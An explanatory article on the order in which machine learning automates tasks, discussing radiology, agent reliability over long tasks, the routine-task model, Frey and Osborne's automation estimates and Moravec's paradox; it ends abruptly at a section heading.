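# Which tasks machine learning automates first, and which may take decades

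## Tasks, jobs and what counts as automating them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs acquire abilities from examples or practice, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Such programs now do a lot of work that once needed a person, but they have taken it over unevenly. Researchers disagree about whether the order depends on how routine the work is, how long evolution had to shape the skill in humans, or how easily someone can check the result. These explanations lead to different forecasts for the work that remains. Comparing them requires being clear about what "automated" means, because people use the word for a task shown in a laboratory video, a product on sale and a profession that has disappeared.

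### Tasks and jobs

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as a translated letter or a folded towel. A job is a bundle of tasks. Radiology shows why the distinction matters. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of machine learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because programs would soon interpret medical images better than these doctors do. He had a point about the narrow task. CheXNet, a program that appeared in 2017, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists. Yet Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that average pay was more than 48% above its 2015 level. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) describes radiologists as still in demand ten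 years after his advice.

Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read images. In a study of three hospitals in 2012, staff radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and to patients, teaching, and reviewing orders for scans. A program that read every image instantly and perfectly would free at most 36% of their time, so each radiologist could do the work of about one and a half. The figure is old, and a radiologist who reads scans remotely all day would free far more. Whether hospitals then need fewer radiologists depends on how many more scans doctors order once scans get quicker. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose 98% within a year. Across America, imaging per insured patient grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008,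 and by Mousa's account hospitals laid off no radiologists.

Employers partly decide where one task ends and the next begins. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The scientist can do a step by hand, or have an AI system do it and then check the result, which the paper calls augmentation. It reserves "automation" for a step whose output goes straight into the next machine step without a human checking it. In the example, the AI system fetches, analyses and drafts, and the person checks only the draft. Checking the draft takes the same effort however many machine steps came before it, so a firm can gain by giving the AI system a step that a person does better, just to avoid interrupting the chain. In American occupational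 data, the paper finds that machine-done steps occur in consecutive blocks far more often than chance would produce. Comparing how well a person and a machine do each step therefore predicts less than one might expect about which of them will do it.

Jobs may not divide cleanly into tasks. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that any list of tasks leaves out the trust between people who work together and the knowledge that nobody can fully write down.

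### Demonstrated, feasible, adopted

A system has demonstrated a task once it has performed the task under conditions its makers chose, which is a low bar. Epoch AI, a research group that graded robots on fourteen practical tasks, describes a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that turned a key in a lockbox and in a door. The robot took about five times as long as a person, its makers had probably trained it on those locks, and it was not shown opening any others. Epoch AI grades a robot on how often it succeeds, how fast it works, what it costs, and whether it can handle objects and places absent from its training, an ability roboticists call transfer. The grades, from lowest to highest, are early research, significant limits in the laboratory, validation in the laboratory, pilot deployment and production deployment.

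A task is feasible once a leading laboratory could build a system that does it, whether or not anyone wants one. This definition follows AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which a task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. The instructions to a related question include the words "Think feasibility, not adoption." Researchers cannot observe feasibility directly, so they have to infer it from demonstrations, tests and deployments. A laboratory may never have built a system that it could build, and a polished video may show a system that works only on the example filmed. Two careful people can therefore date the same milestone years apart.

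Adoption begins when people use the system for real work. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats it as one of four separate stages: a task's exposure to AI, a firm's adoption of it, the reassignment of the task, and a change in employment. Figures cited as forecasts of job loss often measure only exposure. One much-cited estimate from 2023 put 80% of American workers in jobs where at least a tenth of the tasks were "exposed", meaning that a tool built on a language model could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. As Lund and colleagues stress, this measures what the technology of early 2023 could do, and firms may have done nothing with it. The measure is also unreliable. When other researchers repeated the rating with three newer models as judges, the average score varied 3.6-fold.

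In radiology, both feasibility and adoption fall short. Feasibility is limited because some programs lose as much as 20 percentage points of performance on images from a hospital that supplied none of their training data. Even perfect programs would face obstacles to adoption. American regulators set a much higher bar for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one, and malpractice insurers don't cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in their practice.

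### Six kinds of task

Work varies in more ways than a short list can hold, but six kinds of task cover most of the argument.

| Kind of task | What it involves | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined question answering | Giving an answer to a question that has one agreed correct answer | Naming the capital of Australia |
| Bounded optimisation | Finding the best option under fixed rules and a known score | Planning the shortest round for a van with forty parcels |
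| Symbolic manipulation | Transforming formulas, code or proofs by exact rules | Rearranging an equation to solve for one quantity |
| Abstract thinking | Forming concepts and finding structure in problems unlike those seen before | Working out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle from three solved cases |
| Open-ended judgement | Pursuing a goal that is partly unstated, with no quick test of the result | Writing a speech for a friend's wedding |
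| Dexterity | Handling varied objects by touch and sight | Buttoning a child's coat |

These kinds of task overlap, and a single job usually involves several. A radiologist who says whether a wrist is broken answers a well-defined question. Scheduling the day's patients on one scanner is bounded optimisation. Deciding with a surgeon whether a faint shadow justifies an operation is open-ended, because the patient's wishes count and the outcome may take years to show. Guiding a biopsy needle takes dexterity. Symbolic manipulation and abstract thinking are the hardest kinds to tell apart. A mathematician manipulates symbols when working through a proof by familiar steps and thinks abstractly when finding the idea that makes the proof possible, but the finished page may look the same either way.

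### How a machine learning system acquires a skill

A machine learning model is a long list of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. At the start the numbers are arbitrary, and so are the outputs. Training changes the numbers a little at a time to improve the outputs, and training methods differ mainly in how they measure improvement.

In imitation, developers train a model to match human answers. They feed it an X-ray, compare its answer with doctors' answers, and shift each of the model's numbers slightly in whatever direction would have brought the two closer. Then they repeat this with the next X-ray. CheXNet's developers used more than 100,000 X-rays. For a robot, the examples may be recordings of a person steering its arms by remote control. Imitation needs many examples, and they have to resemble the conditions of use. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that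 labels surgical staples as bleeding because staples leave bright streaks in the image. A model that only copies people also has no obvious way to outperform them.

Pretraining is broad training that comes before training for a specific task. Developers of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the data. The developers then fine-tune the model, which means adapting it to a particular task with a much smaller set of examples. Robot makers have adopted the same method. According to Epoch AI, the Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned pretrained model with single-task models across 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. Pretraining requires a very large amount of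 data related to the task and enough computing power to process it.

Reinforcement learning can train a model without example answers. The model makes an attempt, a checker (any procedure that grades attempts, such as the result of a chess game or a suite of tests for code) scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. After enough rounds, the model can develop methods that nobody showed it. This requires a great many attempts, so the method is limited by the resources needed to grade each one and by the harm a failure can do, which is trivial for a chess program but greater for a robot holding a kettle. Some attempts also have to succeed. If only one in a million works, nearly all of them score zero and there is almost nothing to reinforce. The score must also measure the right thing, because training increases whatever the score measures. Developers often combine reinforcement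 learning with other methods, starting with pretraining.

### Why a success rate is not automation

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability s independently of the others, and the task fails if any step fails. The probability of completing the task is then sⁿ. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a hundred-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, even though the two systems would look almost alike in a test of single steps.

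| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real work rarely fails this easily, because people notice and fix mistakes. If a worker, human or machine, catches and fixes nine errors in ten, then at 99% reliability per step only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and success over a hundred steps rises from 37% to 90% with no improvement in the steps themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a case in which errors persist before they cause failure. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing irrecoverably. Without repair, about one run in ten gets through a hundred steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance per step of clearing it,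 about six in ten do.

Sampling several answers at each step and taking a vote can make a long task reliable without any way to repair mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language models that completed the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, without an error in a version that takes just over a million moves. The system handled one move at a time, drawing answers until one led every other by k votes. If a single answer is right 99% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, the vote goes wrong with a probability of about (0.01/0.99)ᵏ. With a lead of four votes, that is about one in a hundred million, so a million moves in a row succeed about 99% of the time. The method requires that someone split the work into steps beforehand and that the right answer at each step be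 likelier than any wrong one, and a great deal of work does not meet these conditions.

AI systems working without human supervision can be poor at noticing errors. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents (language models that act step by step through tools). In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so we can't tell from it how often agents catch an error and go on to succeed.

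Researchers track how task length affects success by measuring a system's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured in skilled human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that success falls with task length because agents fail at a constant rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task would then have a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him that agents fail less often per minute the further they get into a task.

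If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, an agent does worse on short tasks than it would at a constant rate, because the same 50% horizon requires a higher starting rate. At a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would reach 99% on tasks of about seven minutes. On Hamilton's curve, with his typical value for AI agents, it would reach 99% only on tasks of under half a minute. A rival curve that fits slightly better puts the 99% horizon about twenty times higher than Hamilton's does. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

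Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, doubts that the data show a falling failure rate, because the same curve would appear if every task had a constant failure rate and some tasks were harder than others. Zhao also gave two open models the same first steps in a shorter and a longer version of an artificial task, and in all four experiments accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version. So s can depend on n, and the simple formula may overestimate the machine's success rate.

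An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, but one solves the same half of its tasks on every attempt, while the other has a 50% chance on each task. A manager can give the first agent the tasks it solves and keep the rest for people, but someone has to check everything the second one does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures reliability separately from average success. It tests whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it holds up when the wording or the tools change, whether its stated confidence predicts its failures, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. Across 15 models released over two years, reliability improved only slightly, while average success improved much more.

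"Can a machine read X-rays?" is therefore too vague to answer. The question needs to specify a date, a level of reliability and a setting. For example, by what year could a leading laboratory build a system that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays from hospitals outside its training data as reliably as a panel of radiologists, and that refers any image too poor to read to a doctor? Whether and when hospitals would use such a system is a separate question.

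## The view that routine work goes first

The oldest account of which tasks are automated first comes from labour economics, where it began as an explanation of wages. As American firms bought computers, they also employed more graduates, and economists could measure this pattern without knowing how computers made graduates more useful. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, looked for the answer in the tasks workers do. A computer follows stored instructions that specify what to do in every case, so it can replace a worker at any task that somebody can write out as explicit rules. The paper calls such tasks routine.

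A task is routine in this sense if a programmer can write down the rules for doing it. How often people do the task, or how dull they find it, matters little. A taxi driver may cross the same city every day, but in 2003 no programmer could write down the rules for doing so, so city driving counted as non-routine. Adding up a column of figures is routine even for someone who has never done it before.

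### The grid and Polanyi's paradox

Autor and colleagues combine this distinction with one between cognitive and manual work, and predict that computers will affect each of the four resulting categories differently.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Keeping records: computers replace workers | Legal writing: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Truck driving: computers have little effect |

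The paper explains the top right cell with a formula for output, Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ, where R is routine labour, C is computing, N is non-routine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because routine labour and computing are added together, a firm can swap one for the other, and the price of computing sets the wage for routine work. Non-routine labour multiplies that sum, so when computing gets cheaper and firms buy more of it, an extra hour of non-routine work adds more to output. A lawyer, for example, writes better briefs when a search of past cases is quick and complete. The formula leaves out non-routine manual work.

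Much of what people do is non-routine because they can't explain how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of a driver's skill, which schooling in the theory of the motorcar can't replace. Economists now call this Polanyi's paradox. Autor and colleagues use it to mark the limit of what computers can do, since nobody can program rules that workers can't state. On this view, the order of automation depends on how well people understand their own skills, and how hard a task is for humans is a poor guide to it. Most adults can read a scrawled cheque more easily than they can do long division, but they can state the rules only for long division.

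To test the model, the economists matched government descriptions of each occupation with employment data from 1960 to 1998, and set the average for each kind of task in 1960 at 50. By 1998, non-routine analytic work had risen to 59 and non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, had risen to 62, while routine cognitive work had fallen to 44. The shift was largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest, and this link was weak in the 1960s, before computers spread. Non-routine manual work also fell, from 50 to 41, but the model did not attribute this to computers. About two thirds of that fall came before 1980, which suggests other causes.

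This is good evidence about what firms did with computers that followed written rules, but it doesn't show what happens once computers no longer need them. The paper left that question open, saying that non-routine cognitive tasks did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computers. A footnote mentioned neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, as a technology under development that had so far played little part.

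### How machine learning moved the line

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, noted that machines could now do both of the 2003 examples, driving and reading handwriting. Engineers had worked around Polanyi's paradox by collecting examples of the skill instead of putting it into words. A large set of handwriting samples in many styles covers variations that no programmer could list, and engineers can also use it to measure whether a program is improving. Similarly, Google could judge its translation software against United Nations documents that human translators had already put into six languages.

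Frey and Osborne concluded that whether a task was routine would no longer predict whether computers could do it. They claimed instead that, given enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task that did not face one of three engineering bottlenecks.

Perception and manipulation are one bottleneck. Robots struggled to pick out objects in clutter, handle irregular shapes and recover after dropping something. Employers can sometimes avoid these problems by changing the workplace. Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots that Amazon bought in 2012, stuck bar codes on the floor so that its robots could track their position. Builders can make parts of a house in a factory, where the weather doesn't affect the work and the layout stays the same.

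Programs can easily produce new things, but creative intelligence is a bottleneck because it is hard to encode what makes those things valuable. Someone would have to state clearly enough for a program what makes a joke funny or a picture good. Social intelligence, the remaining bottleneck, covers negotiation, persuasion and care. Frey and Osborne pointed out that programs still failed to pass for human even in typed conversation.

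### Where the 47% came from

The study is famous for its estimate that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. Its data came from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by their tasks and the abilities they require. Frey and Osborne merged some entries and dropped others, which left 702 occupations.

They then worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 of the occupations by hand, choosing the ones they were most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming the necessary data existed, and a 0 if not. Cashiers, dishwashers and loan officers got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and chief executives got a 0.

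To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, they picked nine O\*NET ratings that correspond to the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stand for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stand for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stand for social intelligence. The ratings refer to concrete examples. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and open-heart surgery is high.

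A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, then estimated how the nine ratings relate to the labels. It computes a score f for each occupation and converts it into a probability, P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), so a score of zero means 50%. Occupations with similar ratings get similar scores, and the probability for an occupation unlike any of the labelled ones tends towards 50%.

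Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the researchers labelled consistently, but not that their labels were correct, because the classifier learned from some of those labels and was tested against the rest.

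Finally, they calculated that occupations with a probability of 0.7 or more accounted for 47% of American employment in 2010, those below 0.3 for 33%, and those in between for 19%. Maids and delivery drivers, at 0.69, fall just below the high-risk group. Waiters are in it at 0.94, even though the researchers had labelled them 0. The method can override a label that doesn't fit the general pattern, because it treats every label as possibly wrong, but here the original label looks more accurate.

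The results also fit the theory less well than the text of the study suggests. High-risk occupations need more manual dexterity on average than low-risk ones, with a mean rating of 36 against 22, though they should need little if dexterity were a bottleneck. The mean ratings for originality, 32 for high-risk occupations and 51 for low-risk ones, differ in the direction the theory predicts. The classifier had in effect learned that creative and social work is safe from automation and that most manual work is not. This roughly matches its training labels, which marked sewing machine operators and fast-food cooks as automatable and lawyers as not.

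### Scoring tasks instead of jobs

A single probability for an occupation doesn't show how its tasks differ. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, therefore scored 18,156 tasks from the same database for their suitability for machine learning. Each task gets a score on 23 criteria, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*. According to *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, a set of slides on the project, ten people rated each of 2,059 work activities on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers combined the results into scores for tasks and then for some 950 occupations, giving more weight to the more important tasks.

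The rubric replaces the old test of whether someone can state the rules with a test of whether a machine can learn them. According to the slides, most recent progress had come from learning to map inputs to outputs, such as an X-ray to a diagnosis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that machine learning affects different occupations than earlier waves of automation did. Most occupations included at least some suitable tasks, but few were fully automatable, and firms would usually have to redesign jobs to gain anything. In MIT Better World's *Reinventing Jobs*, Brynjolfsson concluded that firms could use the rubric to identify jobs to reorganise rather than eliminate.

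Eloundou and colleagues (2023) narrowed the question to language models. As already mentioned, they estimated that 80% of American workers have jobs with at least a tenth of the tasks exposed. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses the same scores to estimate that around 20% of American tasks are exposed, weighted by the wages paid for them. The two estimates are compatible because the first counts workers and the second counts tasks. If every worker in a country had exactly a tenth of their tasks exposed, and all tasks paid the same, the first measure would be 100% and the second 10%.

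### A paralegal and an electrician

The methods give different results for the same job, such as that of a paralegal, who keeps case files, searches for precedents and drafts documents for lawyers. On the 2003 grid, record-keeping counts as routine and legal writing as non-routine, so computers should take over the filing and make the drafting more productive.

Frey and Osborne give paralegals a 94% probability of full automation. That figure partly reflects their own judgement, because they had hand-labelled the occupation as automatable. They had labelled lawyers as not automatable, and their estimate for lawyers was 3.5%. At the time, software that could sort 570,000 documents in two days already did some of the work of paralegals, and Frey and Osborne expected it to make lawyers more productive in the medium term.

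The suitability rubric scores searching, filing and drafting separately and doesn't predict whether the job survives. The study found few occupations that machines could take over completely, so it would usually recommend rearranging the work. Most of a paralegal's desk work would probably count as exposed under the standard used by Eloundou and colleagues, because a language model can speed up reading and drafting. But a firm whose paralegals work twice as fast might employ fewer of them, or it might take on cases that used to cost too much to prepare.

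Electricians look fairly safe by every method, though not always for a good reason. Rewiring an old house is non-routine manual work on the task grid, and a language model can't pull cable through a wall. Frey and Osborne's classifier gives electricians a 15% chance of automation but gives their helpers 74%, even though helpers also work with their hands in the same cramped spaces. Dexterity can therefore hardly explain the electricians' low score.

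### Which predictions held

Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs at high risk could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", a period that ends in 2033. It is too early to judge their 47% estimate, but their probabilities also imply an order in which jobs would be automated, and they described the probability scale as "a rough timeline".

| Occupation | Probability of full automation, as estimated in 2013 |
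|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 4.2% |
| Developers of software applications | 4.2% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Carpenters | 72% |
| Roofers | 90% |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% |

As a forecast of which tasks machines would learn first, this ranking is nearly backwards. Language models and image generators write prose, draw illustrations, write programs and do mathematics, while people still fix roofs and cook restaurant meals. The probabilities refer to whole occupations, but that doesn't explain why roofers should come before novelists, since both jobs involve more than laying tiles or producing sentences. The study did better on technical writers, whom it labelled automatable and placed at 89%.

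Erdil blames the premise that computers can do only what a programmer can specify, and quotes a sentence from Frey and Osborne to that effect. Frey and Osborne did write that sentence, but they go on to argue that data can replace explicit rules. They foresee programs that learn to write software from large databases of code, and suggest that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable". Their classifier, which gave application developers a 4.2% chance of computerisation, could not take this into account, because none of its nine variables measures how many examples of a job's output exist for a machine to learn from. Writing, pictures and code were available in enormous quantities, but nobody had recorded much of the manual work that roofers do.

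Frey and Osborne kept the old premise only for the creative bottleneck, where they thought someone would have to spell out creative values before a machine could follow them. This is Polanyi's paradox applied to taste. Developers avoided the problem, as they had with handwriting, by training models on examples of what people had made. Whether the results are good literature or art is harder to settle, and is part of the dispute over open-ended judgement. Language models have also overcome the easiest part of the social bottleneck, since they now routinely hold fluent conversations in text.

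The study's assessment of robots has held up much better than its classifier's predictions. It described the problems of perception and manipulation as unlikely to be fully resolved within a decade or two, and the robot that takes five times as long as a person to turn a key suggests this was right. The original 2003 claim also holds within its limits. Software that follows explicit rules did replace routine work, and that work is still easy to automate. The mistake was to infer that everything outside the routine cells was safe, or that machines would take over the rest in order of how close to routine it was.

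More recently, Demirer and colleagues found that the steps people hand over to AI cluster together, which suggests that who does a step depends partly on the steps around it. This casts doubt on any score that rates tasks one at a time, as the grid, the classifier and the rubric all do, using either a task's own properties or the abilities it demands.

### Exposure was never a date

Defenders of these studies can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that readers are wrong to treat a high score as a prediction of unemployment. Frey and Osborne said outright that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, any of which can delay automation for years. The suitability rubric described what machine learning could do in 2018, and the exposure scores described language models in early 2023.

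The reply works better for the later studies than for the one from 2013, in which Frey and Osborne predicted the order of automation. They expected a first wave in transport, offices and factories, then a slowdown while engineers worked on perception and manipulation, and a second wave only after machines had acquired creative and social intelligence. They can disclaim the dates, but image generators and language models have shown that the order was wrong.

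Exposure scores have a different problem: they measure present technology, but economists use them to forecast. Erdil critiques a 2024 calculation by Daron Acemoglu, which concluded that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation multiplies the 20% of tasks exposed to language models by 23%, the share of exposed tasks that would be worth automating at current costs, a figure taken from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. On these, firms save 30% of labour costs, and since labour makes up about half of the total cost, they save 15% overall. Producing the same output for 85% of the cost is a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or about 17.6%. Multiplying this by 4.6% gives roughly 0.8%, close to the published figure.

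Erdil accepts this as an estimate for today's language models with some improvements, but objects that the calculation holds the 20% fixed for a decade. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do that omitted question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics. A forecaster who had scored jobs against that table would have missed most of what mattered by 2025. The suitability rubric is open to the same objection because it dates from years when most successful systems learned to predict labels from examples that people had labelled.

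Erdil advises extrapolating from present abilities only for tasks that machines already do passably, where trends are often reliable. For tasks they can't do at all, the better guide is the task's intrinsic difficulty, which depends on how much data exists, how much effort it takes to tell a good attempt from a bad one, and how efficient the human brain already is at it. Eloundou and colleagues found that tasks requiring scientific skills tend to have low exposure to language models, but Erdil expects such tasks to be among the more exposed to AI in general, because human evolution involved little selection for scientific ability.

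## The view that skills shaped by evolution go last

The idea behind Erdil's expectation about scientific work comes from robotics and predates the economists' task grid. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests and at checkers, but nobody could give a machine a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

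Moravec explained this order by the age of the skills. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection made their brains very good at both. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it. People misjudge how hard these skills are because nearly everyone sees and walks well, while few do mathematics well. Moravec wrote that abstract thought "is not all that intrinsically difficult". Anyone who judges difficulty by human effort will therefore expect machines to acquire skills in roughly the wrong order.

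The idea grew out of a disappointment that Moravec described in *The Universal Robot* (1991). By 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as first-year students. But when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected computers to cameras and robot arms in the early 1970s, even the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Moravec roughly estimated in 1991 that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

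He later pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers slowly flood. In Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He seems to have put social interaction too high, at least when it is typed conversation. Language models now converse fluently in text while robots still struggle with door keys, so the age of a skill can't fully explain when it is automated.

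### What evolution could and couldn't build in

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, tried to correct the explanation. He pointed out that animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. To work out which skills evolution had actually improved, he first asked what evolution could change.

The brain has around 100 billion neurons joined by about 100 trillion connections, called synapses. If the strength of each connection takes one byte to record, a brain holds 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most about 750 megabytes (Erdil uses 400). By either figure, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to store the strengths of the connections.

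In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) gets an even larger gap by counting the bits needed to specify which neurons are connected. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so specifying 10¹⁴ connections takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, while the genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits.

Erdil concludes that genes can specify only general features, such as the brain's layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts. Each brain has to learn the rest during its owner's life. In machine learning terms, evolution designed the network and the training method, and experience does the training. The amount of computation in that training follows from three rough numbers:

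- 10¹⁴ synapses, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second, with each firing counted as one arithmetic operation, make 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second.
- A person lives for about 10⁹ seconds before the age of 30, which makes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in all.

According to Erdil, the leading AI systems of 2024 already used more computation than this, and much more data. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman. They weren't, so the brain must have better methods for at least some tasks. Its methods aren't better for every task, because a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them.

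The estimate could be wrong by a lot. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and preferred a wider range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 10²² to 10²⁶ over 10⁹ seconds. He thought 10¹⁵ a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. Erdil's conclusion holds near the middle of that range. But Carlsmith didn't rule out that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second, though he put the chance below 10%. A lifetime would then come to more than 10³⁰ operations, and the brain's lead might come from computing power alone, without better methods.

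Zador concludes instead from the size of the genome that most animal behaviour is innate, and that genes encode it in compressed form, as rules for wiring the brain. A colt, for example, walks within hours of birth, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind of burrow its own species digs. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) studies this compression in artificial networks. Whether Erdil or Zador is right, people start with an advantage over machines in evolutionarily old skills. If Zador is right, though, the advantage is larger than Erdil's calculation suggests, because the calculation counts one lifetime of learning and omits the selection among countless animals that shaped the brain's wiring.

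### Old, valuable and much the same in everyone

Erdil expects the brain's methods to be hard to beat at skills that are old and that mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Age matters because natural selection works slowly. Even antibiotic resistance, which can determine whether a bacterium survives, can take hundreds of generations to spread in a laboratory. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly, so selection for it was weak until humans developed culture. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent to have undergone much selection.

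The argument assumes that evolution still had room to improve these skills. If it had found the best possible way to grasp a branch early on, the next hundred million years would not have improved that skill. Erdil treats machines' poor performance at such tasks as a sign that the extra time did help, but he doesn't consider this conclusive. He also expects a task to be automated early if developers can train a system on far more examples than a person encounters in a lifetime.

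Erdil proposes using the variation in people's performance as a proxy for how strongly selection acted on a skill, which nobody can measure directly. Strong selection tends to leave people alike. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's for genetic reasons, whereas one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. A wide gap between average and top performers after equal training therefore suggests that selection on the skill was weak and that machines will take over the task early.

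In a podcast with Barnett, when both were researchers at Epoch AI, Erdil estimated that computers needed about a 100,000-fold gain from hardware and software to go from middling club player to world champion at chess. Human brains differ little in size or energy use, so most people must be using theirs very inefficiently when they play chess. Barnett contrasted chess with assembling flat-pack furniture, which most people can do, though some are slow, often because they get bored.

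The proxy can mislead because some tasks leave no room to excel. If a wardrobe stands up and its doors close, nobody could have assembled it much better, so a narrow gap in performance between people may reflect the task more than the evolution of hands. People differ enormously at juggling, which also takes hands, although much of that difference comes from practice. Erdil calls the proxy one signal among many.

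He combined these considerations into a forecast.

| Work | Erdil's expectation in December 2024 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Early | Recent skill with wide gaps between people, though good data are scarce |
| Software engineering | Early | Recent skill, with a great deal of code to learn from |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Plentiful data and wide gaps between artists |
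| Senior management, where it can be done remotely | Partly early | People are bad at it, but data are scarce, and law and custom favour human managers |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | Heavy demands on perception and dexterity |

Working in person doesn't by itself put a job in the last row. Teachers and pharmacists usually work face to face, but Erdil thinks their jobs need no complex motor skill.

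Language models already wrote code and image generators already made pictures when Erdil published the list, so those forecasts were safer than the one about research mathematics. That bolder forecast looks good after a year in which AI systems proved many open conjectures.

### Narayanan's missing tasks

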